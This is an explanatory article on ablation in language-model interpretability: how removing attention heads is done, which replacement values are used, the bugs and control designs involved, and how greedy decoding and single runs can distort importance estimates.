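# Measuring the importance of language model components by ablation: errors from top-pick selection, greedy decoding and single runs

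## What does it mean to ablate a component and call it important?

Ablation is a method for finding which parts of a neural network a given behaviour depends on. An experimenter switches off one part of a trained model and compares the model's scores on the same inputs with and without that part. In work on language models, the part is most often an attention head, and researchers use the drop in score to measure the head's importance. They use these measurements to explain how a model arrives at its answers, to choose parts to delete to make the model smaller (pruning), and to find places where they can edit its behaviour.

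Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the rise of ablation to the limits of attention plots. Early studies plotted which words a head gave weight to and treated the plot as an explanation. Work from 2019 then showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction, so a plot alone could not show which patterns mattered. Removing a head and measuring the model's predictions again tests whether the head affects them.

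### The parts of a language model

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

Between its input and output, a language model has a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and one MLP block. A head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens up to that point and sums the information it extracts from them in proportion to those weights. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network made of units called neurons) processes each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks all add their outputs to a running total called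 the residual stream. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the cumulative sum of embeddings, attention heads and MLPs. The model computes its logits from the final sum. Because these outputs are added together, an experimenter can remove one and leave the rest of the sum at that point unchanged.

A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can switch off separately, such as an attention head, an MLP block, a whole layer, a neuron or a single weight. GPT-2 small, an old model that is still a common test case, has 144 attention heads (12 in each of its 12 layers), and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024.

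### One prompt, run twice

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used a simple copying task. Each prompt consists of four common words, a full stop, and the first three words again, and the correct continuation is the fourth word. For example, the prompt could be "River paper stone cloud. River paper stone", and the answer would be "cloud".

In the intact run, GPT-2 small turns the tokens into embeddings, and each of the twelve heads in the first layer computes an output. The model joins these outputs end to end, and a matrix called the output projection mixes them into one vector, which the model adds to the residual stream. The MLP block then adds its own output to the stream. Eleven more layers do the same, and the final logits give "cloud" a probability of, say, 0.44.

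The ablated run is identical to the intact run up to the layer that contains the chosen head. The experimenter then sets that head's part of the joined vector to zero, before the projection mixes it with the others. Every later step uses the altered stream, and the probability of "cloud" comes out at, say, 0.29. The natural logarithm of the probability is −0.82 in the intact run and −1.24 in the ablated run, a drop of 0.42 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm).

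These probabilities are invented but realistic in size. Huang measured an average log-probability of −0.83 nats for the intact model on this task. Ablating the five heads with the largest effects, one at a time, lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats on prompts not used to choose them. A drop of that size multiplies the probability of the right word by about two thirds.

### The ablation effect

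Write $s(x)$ for the intact model's score on a prompt $x$, and $s_{\setminus c}(x)$ for its score with component $c$ ablated. The effect on that one prompt is

$$d_c(x) = s(x) - s_{\setminus c}(x).$$

A claim about importance concerns many prompts, so it needs a stated population $D$, for example all copying prompts that one can build from a given word list. The ablation effect is the average over that population:

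$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,d_c(x)\,].$$

Nobody observes $\Delta_c$ directly. An experiment on $n$ prompts drawn from $D$ gives an estimate,

$$\hat{\Delta}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_c(x_i),$$

and another $n$ prompts would give a somewhat different one. The population value is a fixed number once the model, the component, the score, the population and the manner of ablation are fixed. If any of these changes, so does the quantity that the experiment estimates. A head can have a large effect on copying and next to none on arithmetic.

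A positive effect means that the model did worse without the component, but papers differ on the sign. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses loss, where higher is worse, and therefore subtracts the intact value from the ablated one. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports changes in accuracy, so a harmful removal appears as a negative number. Li and Janson also score the ablated model against the intact model's predictions rather than the correct answers, so their measure captures a component's effect on the model's output even where the model is wrong.

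Calling a component "important" in this sense means that the model needs it for a task. Bair and colleagues found heads whose removal made a model much worse at mathematics, but when they kept the heads tied to a task and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly. Such heads are necessary for the task but are not a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections that performs the task.

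### What goes in the component's place

A component cannot simply be absent, because later parts of the network expect a vector of a certain length. Ablation therefore means replacing the component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, and running the rest of the model on the result. Four replacements are common:

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a set of prompts.
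- Resample ablation puts in the output that the component produced on another prompt, drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, puts in the constant that leaves the ablated model with the lowest expected loss. They search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

The choice can change the measured effect several times over, so a reported effect should always come with the replacement that produced it.

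Activation patching is a related method that often measures how much a component restores, whereas ablation measures how much performance drops without it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a version in which the experimenter records a component's output on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserts it while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris", the component carried something that the answer needs.

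Gould and colleagues separate two routes by which a head's output can influence the logits. The direct effect is the change that results when the experimenter replaces the head's output only in the final sum at the end of the model. The indirect effect is the change that results when later components receive the replacement but the final sum keeps the original output. The total effect comes from replacing the output for every later use, and this is the ablation effect defined above. It can be smaller than the direct effect because later components sometimes change their output to make up for the missing one (self-repair).

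Direct, indirect and total effects can give quite different results for the same head. Gould and colleagues studied a head in Pythia-1.4B that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second", and measured how much it reduced the model's loss on different kinds of text. Using mean ablation throughout, they found that text calling for such a next-in-line word accounted for 38% of the reduction by direct effect, 27% by total effect and 6.5% by indirect effect.

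### Greedy search, greedy decoding and seeds

The word "greedy" has two unrelated uses in this literature. Greedy search builds a set of components one at a time, adding whichever looks best given the earlier picks and never revising a choice. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses this method, adding at each step the head whose removal causes the largest further drop while the earlier picks stay suppressed. Bair and colleagues needed 5,120 evaluations to find five heads among the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. They also tried a variant that scores each head once and takes the top five, which needed 1,024 evaluations. They call it "one-shot greedy", but it ignores the earlier picks, so it is better described as top-pick selection.

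A language model writes one token at a time. Under greedy decoding, which papers often call "temperature 0", it always takes the most probable next token. Sampled decoding draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, usually with settings that trim or sharpen them. A greedy run gives one text per prompt, and repeating it gives the same text. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), a study of how models respond to pressure from users, therefore reports a single deterministic run in each cell of its main results, then repeats the comparison with sampled decoding and three seeds.

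A seed is the number that fixes a random choice, so that someone else can reproduce it. Ablation experiments contain up to four such choices:

| Seed | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Decoding | Which tokens the model draws when it samples text |
| Data | Which prompts enter the experiment, and which of them serve to choose components (discovery set) or to measure the chosen ones (held-out set) |
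| Control draw | Which other components the experimenter ablates for comparison |
| Training | The model's starting weights and the order of its training data, and so the trained model itself |

"Three seeds" tells the reader little unless the author says what the seeds control. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), on the evaluation of language models, reports a generation seed of 1234 and notes that it has no effect because the temperature is 0. Huang set seeds for the data and the control draws, and used models that others had already trained. Varying the training seed takes more compute because the model has to be retrained. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) retrained a task-specific policy from five seeds and repeated the same head ablation on each resulting policy.

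### Standard errors and confidence intervals

If an experimenter repeated the whole measurement many times, each time with fresh prompts from the same population, the estimates would scatter around the population value. The standard error is the typical size of that scatter. If the prompts are drawn independently, the experimenter can estimate it from a single experiment by dividing the standard deviation of the per-prompt effects by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many prompts.

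A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method whose ranges contain the population value about 95% of the time over many repetitions. When the estimates follow a bell curve, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is such a range.

Huang used the bootstrap instead. This method draws 100 prompts with replacement from the 100 held-out prompts, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recomputes the average effect. Huang repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. For the 0.412-nat effect above, the interval runs from 0.353 to 0.474, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.03. The interval reflects only variation between prompts, so another trained model or another ablation method could give a result well outside it.

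Bair and colleagues report that removing five heads from Llama 3.1 8B changed its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by −40.6 ± 6.8 points. They call such figures confidence intervals, but 6.8 is the standard deviation over three seeds. A 95% confidence interval for the average of three runs, calculated with the usual small-sample formula, would be about two and a half times as wide.

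### The common recipe

With these terms in place, a common way of finding "the important heads" fits in four steps:

1. Ablate every head alone, once, let the model answer a set of prompts by greedy decoding, and record the drop in accuracy.
2. In each layer, keep the head with the largest drop and call it the detected one. This is argmax selection.
3. Ablate the detected head, or all the detected heads together.
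4. Report the drop as their importance.

The recipe combines practices from several studies, and individual studies depart from it in places. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, an early source of head ablation, zeroed heads one at a time and found that only 8 of the 96 encoder self-attention heads in a translation model significantly changed its score when removed. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) computes head scores from 128 samples of each of three reasoning datasets and uses greedy decoding for all evaluations. Bair and colleagues rank heads across the whole model, not layer by layer. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected when its effect lies two standard deviations from the mean effect, instead of picking a single top head.

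All four steps have weaknesses. The first step tests heads only one at a time, and its result depends on the replacement value, one scored text per prompt, and a single run. The second step discards every runner-up, even a very close one. For example, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) lists two layer 11 heads tied at 1.86 logits among its largest effects. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does not name a best layer, because ties can decide the winner, which then changes with the seed. If the final drop is measured on the same prompts that were used to pick the head, it is likely to be too large. The recipe also lacks a matched control, which would ablate other components, similar in number, layer or size of disturbance, to show the effect of an arbitrary removal.

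Authors disagree about how many times such a control should be repeated. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares its chosen heads with random heads from the same layers. It accepts a single seed when the random heads have little effect, but recommends at least five when they have a large effect.

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the second kind. Removing one head cut a model's accuracy on GSM8K from 60.4% to 2.6%, and removing the matching head in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, cut it from 68.8% to 1.4%. The researchers then removed three randomly chosen early-layer heads from the larger model, one at a time. Removing two of them made almost no difference, but removing the third lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. The researchers drew no conclusion about the original head and called for testing 10 to 20 random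 heads per group of layers first.

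## Is the effect due to the component or to the way it was removed?

An ablation can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to what the component computes. The code may remove something other than the intended component. The replacement value may cause errors in later layers. The component may also sit at a point in the network where any disturbance does harm. Experimenters can test for each of these, but a control sampled only once can be as misleading as no control.

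### Cutting in the right place

In GPT-2 small, each head outputs a vector $z_h$ of 64 numbers, and the output projection is a matrix $W_O$ that multiplies the joined vector of 768. The matrix has one slice per head, $W_O^{(h)}$, so the layer's output is a sum over heads (leaving aside a constant bias):

$$y = W_O\,[z_1; z_2; \dots; z_{12}] = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z_h.$$

Setting $z_h$ to zero deletes one term of this sum and leaves the other eleven alone, which is what ablating head $h$ should mean.

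A programmer may instead let the layer return $y$ and then set 64 of its 768 numbers, or channels, to zero, assuming that the first 64 belong to the first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on. But each channel of $y$ is itself a sum over all the heads:

$$y_j = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \big[W_O^{(h)} z_h\big]_j.$$

The mistaken ablation therefore removes every head's contribution to 64 channels and leaves the intended head's contribution to the other 704 in place.

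A made-up layer with two heads and two channels shows the difference between removing a head and zeroing a channel. Suppose the heads output 3 and 1, and the matrix combines them into $y_1 = 1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 1 = 5$ and $y_2 = 4 \cdot 3 - 1 \cdot 1 = 11$. Removing the first head leaves $(2, -1)$, but mistakenly zeroing the first channel leaves $(0, 11)$. This removes the 3 that the first head contributed to the first channel but not the 12 it contributed to the second. It also removes the 2 that came from the second head.

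Experimenters usually make such changes with a hook, a function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen module. To remove a single head, the hook has to act on the input of the output projection, where the heads are still separate. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* places it there. A hook on the attention layer's output can't isolate one head because the heads have already been summed. It does work for removing the whole attention layer, since nothing in the sum should stay.

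Huang found the mistaken hook in existing ablation code and measured its effect. On the copying task, the effects of the 144 heads under the wrong hook and under the right one had a correlation of 0.057, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no linear relation. The five heads with the largest effects under the wrong hook were all different from the five under the right one. Two random sets of five heads would have no overlap about 84% of the time, so the wrong hook did no better than chance at finding the right heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five heads again did not overlap.

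The mistake is not visible in the output, because the wrong hook still changes the logits and produces a ranking with a clear top pick. Huang therefore tested the hook before the experiment, checking that it zeroes exactly the requested head's numbers, that it leaves every other number unchanged, and that removing it restores the original output exactly.

### What Huang's controls establish

With the correct hook in place, Huang tested whether the heads with the largest effects do more than arbitrary heads would. Before measuring any head, Huang split 200 copying prompts into 100 for discovery and 100 held out. Huang used the log-probability of the correct word as the score because GPT-2 small already gets 99.5% of the prompts right, and accuracy might not show a loss of confidence.

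The five heads with the largest effects on the discovery prompts were heads 0, 7 and 10 in the first layer (layer 0), head 3 in the second, and head 0 in the last. Their average effect on the held-out prompts was the 0.412 nats given earlier. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed between the two halves (a rank correlation of 0.974).

Huang compared this figure with two controls. For the random-head control, the program drew five heads from all 144 and averaged their effects, repeating this 1,000 times. The averages centred on 0.029 nats, and the middle 90% ran from −0.033 to 0.113. For the layer-matched control, each draw replaced the chosen heads with others from the same layers: three from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11. These averages centred on 0.051 nats, and the middle 90% ran from 0.001 to 0.098. No average from either control reached 0.412 nats.

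A p-value summarises such a comparison. If $k$ of $B$ control draws match or exceed the result for the chosen heads, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

With $k = 0$ and $B = 1{,}000$, this gives 1/1,001, or about 0.001, the smallest p-value that 1,000 draws allow. It shows only that no draw was as extreme as the observed result, not how far outside the control range that result lies. More draws could have made the p-value smaller.

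These controls are weaker than they look. The chosen heads had the five largest effects on the discovery prompts, so no control set could have had a larger average there. A control set could have had a larger average on the held-out prompts only if the ranking had changed a great deal, and it barely changed. The test therefore confirms that the ranking carries over to new prompts, but five heads whose removal damages every kind of text would also pass it.

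The controls also don't involve removing five heads together. Huang built both from the list of 144 single-head effects, which took almost no extra compute. The 0.412 nats is likewise an average over five separate ablations, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show what would happen if the five heads were removed together.

To test whether the five heads matter specifically for copying, Huang also measured their effects on 200 small sums. GPT-2 small answers none of them correctly, but the log-probability of the right answer can still fall. The average effect was 0.412 nats on copying and about 0.27 nats on arithmetic, a difference of 0.139 nats, so roughly two thirds of the damage also appeared on a task unrelated to copying. Random sets of five heads gave differences centred on 0.011 nats, with the middle 90% between −0.130 and 0.163, and the p-value was 0.078.

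Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the outcome. The five-head effect again exceeded both controls (p = 0.001), but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats, and more than a quarter of random sets favoured copying at least as strongly (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, by contrast, 0.492 of the 0.586 nats were specific to copying, and no random set matched that.

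Removing any of these heads reliably lowers GPT-2 small's performance, but there is little reason to call them copying heads. Three of them are in the first layer, so removing them disturbs every later layer. The only comparison task Huang tried was arithmetic, which is an awkward choice because the model cannot do it. Huang therefore claims only that the effect is larger than that of matched controls, and makes no claim about what the heads compute.

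### Zero, mean or another input's value

Huang used zero ablation throughout and lists this as a limit, because the model never saw a head output exactly zero in training. Splitting a head's output into two parts makes the problem clearer:

$$z_h(x) = \bar{z}_h + \big(z_h(x) - \bar{z}_h\big).$$

An attention head's output can be split into its average and its variation from prompt to prompt. Mean ablation removes only the variation, while zero ablation also removes the average. If a head adds nearly the same vector whatever the text, later layers can depend on that vector as a fixed offset. Zeroing the head then does damage even though its output carries no information about the current prompt.

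In an informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the measured effect of an attention head depended on how it was removed. The experimenter had trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the residual stream as thousands of features of which only a few are active at once, and had found a feature that responds to repeated words. On 2,000 prompts in which a pair of tokens starts to recur, zeroing head 3 of layer 12 (L12H3) cut the feature's activation by 57%, while mean ablation of the same head raised it by 7%. The zero-ablation result suggested that this one head drove the feature, but under mean ablation no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14%. The two methods did agree in another case, where ablating head 6 cut a different feature by about 30% either way. The comparison covers one layer of one model and did not include resample ablation.

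The mean-ablation result may also be misleading. The experimenter averaged the head's output over the same prompts, all of which repeat a token. If the head sent the same "something is repeating" signal on every prompt, the average would contain that signal and mean ablation would restore it. Zero ablation can make a head seem to have a role it doesn't have, and mean ablation over a narrow set of prompts can miss a role it does have. Averaging over ordinary text as well would help to tell these cases apart.

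Resample ablation often does more damage than zero ablation, even though it inserts a value that the component really did produce. In the 2024 workshop paper *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated randomly chosen attention neurons (single numbers within the heads' outputs) in four models. With half of the neurons ablated, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 49.7% under mean ablation, 48.0% under zero ablation, and between 18% and 27% under three versions of resampling. Their own method, which replaces each neuron's value with its most common one, did best at 51.3%.

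No replacement method did the least damage in every case. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, setting neurons to zero preserved the most accuracy once 90% of them were ablated, and resampling their values from random tokens gave the lowest loss. Pochinkov and colleagues drew their resampled values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. Values from prompts of the same kind as the test prompts would probably do less damage.

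Even then, resampling disturbs the model more than mean ablation does. Write $\sigma^2$ for the average squared distance between a component's output and its mean, and $x'$ for an independent prompt. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar{z} - z(x)\|^2 = \sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|z(x') - z(x)\|^2 = 2\sigma^2.$$

Resampling replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. Both outputs vary around the mean, so the typical disturbance is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as with mean ablation. If damage grows with the square of the disturbance, as it often does for small disturbances, resampling does about twice as much damage as mean ablation of the same component.

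### The least harmful constant

If the choice of replacement can change the result this much, an experimenter needs a reason to prefer one. Li and Janson start from the premise that a measure of importance should reflect the best performance the model could have achieved without the component. They separate two ways in which a replacement lowers performance, deletion and spoofing, and only deletion counts toward the component's importance. Deletion is the loss of the information about the prompt that the component passed to later layers. Spoofing is the harm from the information that the replacement passes on instead. That information may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with the information from the intact components and produce a state that never arose in training.

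Their remedy is optimal ablation, the least harmful constant. Let $M(x)$ be the intact model's prediction, $M_c(x, a)$ its prediction when component $c$ outputs $a$, and $L$ the loss between the two. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L\big(M_c(x,a),\, M(x)\big).$$

If the replacement $A$ is drawn at random, independently of the prompt $x$, the expected loss is the average of $g(A)$ over the draws, which cannot be lower than the minimum, $g(a^*)$. In zero ablation and mean ablation, $A$ always takes the same value, and in resample ablation it comes from another prompt. All of these methods remove all the information the component carried about the current prompt. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond $g(a^*)$ must come from spoofing.

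They tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For comparison they used counterfactual ablation, which replaces the component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. That replacement fits the context well, but the method works only for tasks where someone can construct a matching prompt. The middle column below is calculated from the medians they report across attention heads and MLP blocks.

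| Replacement | Damage to the typical component, as a multiple of optimal ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0.907 |

On this account, about 89% of the damage from zeroing a typical component is spoofing. Resampling does nearly twice as much damage as mean ablation, close to what the $\sqrt{2}$ argument predicts. Zero ablation also ranks the components differently, which matters more than the inflated damage if only the ranking is needed.

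The choice of replacement values can also change how good a whole circuit looks. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand which connections in GPT-2 small carry out the "Mary and John" task, and Li and Janson used a search program to look for better circuits. When they replaced the excluded connections with older kinds of zero-information values or with counterfactual values, the program found smaller circuits with 84 to 85% less loss than the hand-made one. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-made one had only 29% less loss.

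Optimal ablation needs a separate search for every component, and the search may not find the true minimum. The constant is also fitted to a set of prompts, so the effect has to be measured on different ones. In a separate experiment on where models store facts, Li and Janson fitted on 60% of the prompts and measured on the remaining 40%.

By its definition, optimal ablation gives zero importance to some components that the model needs. If a component outputs the same useful vector on every prompt of a task, optimal ablation can replace the output with that same vector, which changes nothing. Mean ablation over the task's own prompts has the same limit. Both methods measure only how much the model needs the component's information about the particular prompt.

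### What any disturbance of that size would do

A less disruptive replacement reduces the damage caused by the ablation itself, but some positions in a network are sensitive to any change. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) measured how much of the effect of ablating a block comes from the size and location of the disturbance alone. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, an alternative to attention that reads the image's patches as a sequence. The paper's measurements don't apply directly to language models, but its method works in any network with a residual stream.

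Mean ablation of a block adds a disturbance $\delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream, where $x$ is the block's true output. For the size-matched null, Kousar and Zia added the same numbers in shuffled order, $\Pi\delta$, using one fixed shuffle of the channels for all images. Shuffling leaves the length unchanged, $\|\Pi\delta\| = \|\delta\|$, so the disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. The content effect of a block is

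$$C = \text{accuracy under the null} - \text{accuracy under the real ablation}.$$

If removing the block lowers accuracy by 2 points and the shuffled disturbance lowers it by 1.5, then $C$ is 0.5 points, and any disturbance of the same size would have caused most of the drop.

They ran ten shuffles per block on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating a single block lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 points. Block L2B4 caused the largest drop, so it would top any importance ranking, but its shuffled disturbances lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average, slightly more than the real ablation. Averaged over the model's twelve blocks, the content effect had a 90% interval of −0.044 to +0.016 points, well inside the 0.10-point margin they had set before the main runs. For only one block did the real ablation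 do clearly more harm than the shuffled disturbances.

A null that always matched the real ablation would be useless, so Kousar and Zia tried the same test on two image classifiers that use only attention. Real ablations lowered accuracy more than their nulls did, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point in Swin-T. Those models also lose more accuracy per block, which leaves more room for a content effect. As a share of the damage, the content effect was 0.20 in MambaVision, close to Swin-T's 0.24 and far below DeiT-Small's 0.91. MambaVision's attention blocks do carry content, since removing all six together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, while shuffled disturbances at the same six places lowered it by 7.8 even when they kept the alignment between blocks.

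The result also depends on the choice of score. Almost every block differed from its null when scored by the log-probability of the correct class, though never by much more than 0.1 nats. Kousar and Zia attribute this to changes in confidence, because the correct class's rank among all classes moved about equally under real and shuffled disturbances.

The null matches the real ablation in size and place but not in direction. If later layers are especially sensitive to the direction of the real ablation, that sensitivity counts as content. Shuffling can also be unnaturally disruptive, because it moves large values into channels that normally hold small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the null caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation a drop of only 1.4. As a check, Kousar and Zia also flipped the signs of randomly chosen channels instead of shuffling them. This keeps each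 channel's magnitude but leaves about half the disturbance unchanged, so the null is weaker. In MambaVision, both versions led to the same conclusion.

The mean also has to come from the same kind of inputs the model is tested on. In a test on larger images, the average content effect was 0.23 points with means from those images and −0.005 points with means computed earlier on smaller ones. The earlier means added a further disturbance to both the real ablation and the null, which hid the difference between them.

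### One control draw is not a distribution

Shuffles and control heads are both chosen at random. Kousar and Zia measured a content effect of 1.65 points for the first block of Swin-T with a single shuffle, but the average over ten shuffles was 0.32. In the largest MambaVision model, three blocks looked content-specific after one shuffle but not after ten.

Control heads can vary even more. The pruning study from the end of the last section, *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed three random early-layer heads from each of two models. In the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the three removals changed accuracy by +0.4, −3.2 and +4.6 points, while removing the head under study lowered it by 57.8 points. In the larger model, one of the three was the head whose removal lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. An experimenter who tested only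 one of those three control heads, chosen at random, would have had a two-in-three chance of missing that effect.

Three draws are also too few for a strong test. By the formula for $p$ above, a head that beats all three controls has a p-value of 1/4. Beating ten controls gives 1/11, about 0.09, and reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes nineteen. The study's own request for 10 to 20 random heads per group of layers therefore allows a head to reach that threshold only with 19 or 20 controls. More draws also make the controls more likely to include a rare, very damaging head. If one early head in ten is like that, the chance of drawing none is 73% with three draws, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty.

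Even a large set of control heads would not show whether the model in that study could no longer do the mathematics or could no longer write its answer in the expected form. Both failures lower the score equally, and the researcher had not separated them.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* removes whole groups of heads at once and compares each chosen group with a random group that has the same number of heads in each layer. It also removes every head in those layers to get an upper bound on the damage. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, removing six chosen heads lowered accuracy on a copying task from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing the random group lowered it to 10.6%, and removing every head in the layers lowered it to zero. Based on that one random group, about a third of the damage from removing the six heads would have come from removing any six in the same layers.

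Each of the main results relies on a single random group of heads. In an appendix, the author, Yongzhong Xu, drew eight more groups for three larger models. The chosen heads in this test were those that put at least ten times as much attention on the word to be copied as evenly spread attention would. The figures show copying accuracy after each random group was removed, so a value above the intact model's means that the removal improved accuracy.

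| Model | Intact | Original draw | Mean of eight new draws | Standard deviation | Range of new draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.40 | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.49 | 3.85–15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 8.20 | 0.65–28.30% |

In OLMo 1B, almost any draw of heads would have worked. In Pythia 1B, removing the original draw raised accuracy ninefold, and none of the eight new draws raised it as much. Removing other draws eliminated most of the model's ability to copy. Xu tried to identify which heads in the original draw caused the increase by removing the most likely ones separately, but could not reproduce it.

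The causal claim holds in all three models, since removing the chosen heads reduced accuracy to 0.05% or less, below every control draw. But in Pythia 1B, the size of the advantage over the controls depends almost entirely on which random group the experimenter used.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* gives the rule that one draw of random heads is enough if those heads have a small effect in one direction. But the experimenter has to judge this from that single draw. In the pruning study's 7-billion-parameter model, the effects of two of the three control heads would have passed as small, and an experimenter following the rule would have stopped before testing the third.

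The rule is also hard to apply consistently. Xu describes the control effects in the main results as small and one-sided, but removing the random group lowered OLMoE's accuracy by 3.5 points, from 4.8. It raised OLMo 1B's accuracy by 1.2 points, a larger change than the 0.95-point drop from removing the chosen heads. The eight extra draws do not settle these cases, because they were matched to a larger set of heads than the three or four used in the main results.

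Fixing the number of draws before seeing any of them avoids the problem. Once someone has measured every head, averaging single-head effects for each draw takes almost no compute, which is how Huang could run 1,000 draws on a laptop processor. When the experimenter removes a group together, each draw needs a new evaluation, so nineteen controls make the experiment about twenty times as long as measuring the chosen group alone.

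## What does greedy decoding hide?

A score based on greedy decoding depends only on whether the right token was the most probable, so a right answer at 51% counts the same as one at 99%. An ablation can therefore change the model's probabilities a lot without affecting the score. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, even a slight change in probabilities can alter the score.

### Two prompts, five scores

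Suppose an experimenter ablates one head on two prompts, each with only two possible answers. On prompt A, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.90 to 0.55. The right answer is still more probable, so the greedy output stays the same. On prompt B, the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49. The wrong answer is now more probable, so the greedy output becomes wrong. Greedy accuracy over the two prompts drops from 100% to 50%.

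Under sampled decoding, the model's chance of giving the right answer equals the probability it assigns to that answer. Expected accuracy is therefore 70.5% before the ablation (the average of 0.90 and 0.51) and 52% after it, a drop of 18.5 points. Nearly all of this drop comes from prompt A, whereas the greedy drop comes entirely from prompt B.

Three other scores use the probabilities directly. One is the right answer's log-probability. Another is the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the rival's. The third, the KL divergence, measures how far the ablated model's probabilities $Q$ have moved from the intact model's probabilities $P$, over all possible tokens $t$:

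$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

| Score | Change on prompt A | Change on prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy | 0 points | 100 points | 50 points |
| Expected sampled accuracy | 35 points | 2 points | 18.5 points |
| Log-probability | 0.49 nats | 0.04 nats | 0.27 nats |
| Logit difference | 2.00 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| KL divergence | 0.293 nats | 0.0008 nats | 0.147 nats |

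Greedy accuracy is the only measure that shows the larger change on prompt B. If a different head had caused each change, selecting the head with the largest effect on greedy accuracy would keep the one that moved a probability by two percentage points and discard the one that moved it by 35.

The sampled figure applies when the model draws from its unaltered probabilities. Most systems first divide the logits by a number called the temperature, and values below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, the average drop in the example is 20.8 points, and it approaches the greedy figure of 50 as the temperature approaches zero.

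The same thing happens on a full set of prompts. Let $m(x)$ be the right answer's logit minus the logit of its strongest rival on prompt $x$, and suppose that the ablation lowers this margin by $\delta(x)$. A right greedy answer turns wrong only if the margin was positive and no larger than the reduction, so

$$\text{greedy drop} = \Pr(0 < m \le \delta) - \Pr(\delta < m \le 0),$$

where the second term counts wrong answers that the ablation turns right. The greedy drop depends on how many prompts were close to a tie as well as on what the component does. If an ablation lowers every margin by 0.5, accuracy falls by 20 points on a set where a fifth of the margins lie between 0 and 0.5, and by one point on a set where a hundredth of them do.

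One way to deal with near-ties is to exclude them. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) looks for the heads involved when persuasive text changes a model's decision. It ranks heads by the average change in probability, using only pairs of prompts on which the decision changed and the winning option led by at least 0.10 in probability. This filter would exclude Prompt B. On one dataset it kept only 277 of 1,179 pairs for Llama 3 8B and 142 for Gemma 3 12B, so the ranking describes only the minority of cases in which the model had a clear preference both times.

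### Floors and ceilings

A ceiling effect occurs when the intact model does so well that a harmful ablation may barely lower its score. A floor effect occurs when the model does so badly that its score can't fall further. GPT-2 small was near the ceiling on copying and at the floor on arithmetic, so Huang scored log-probability to avoid both effects.

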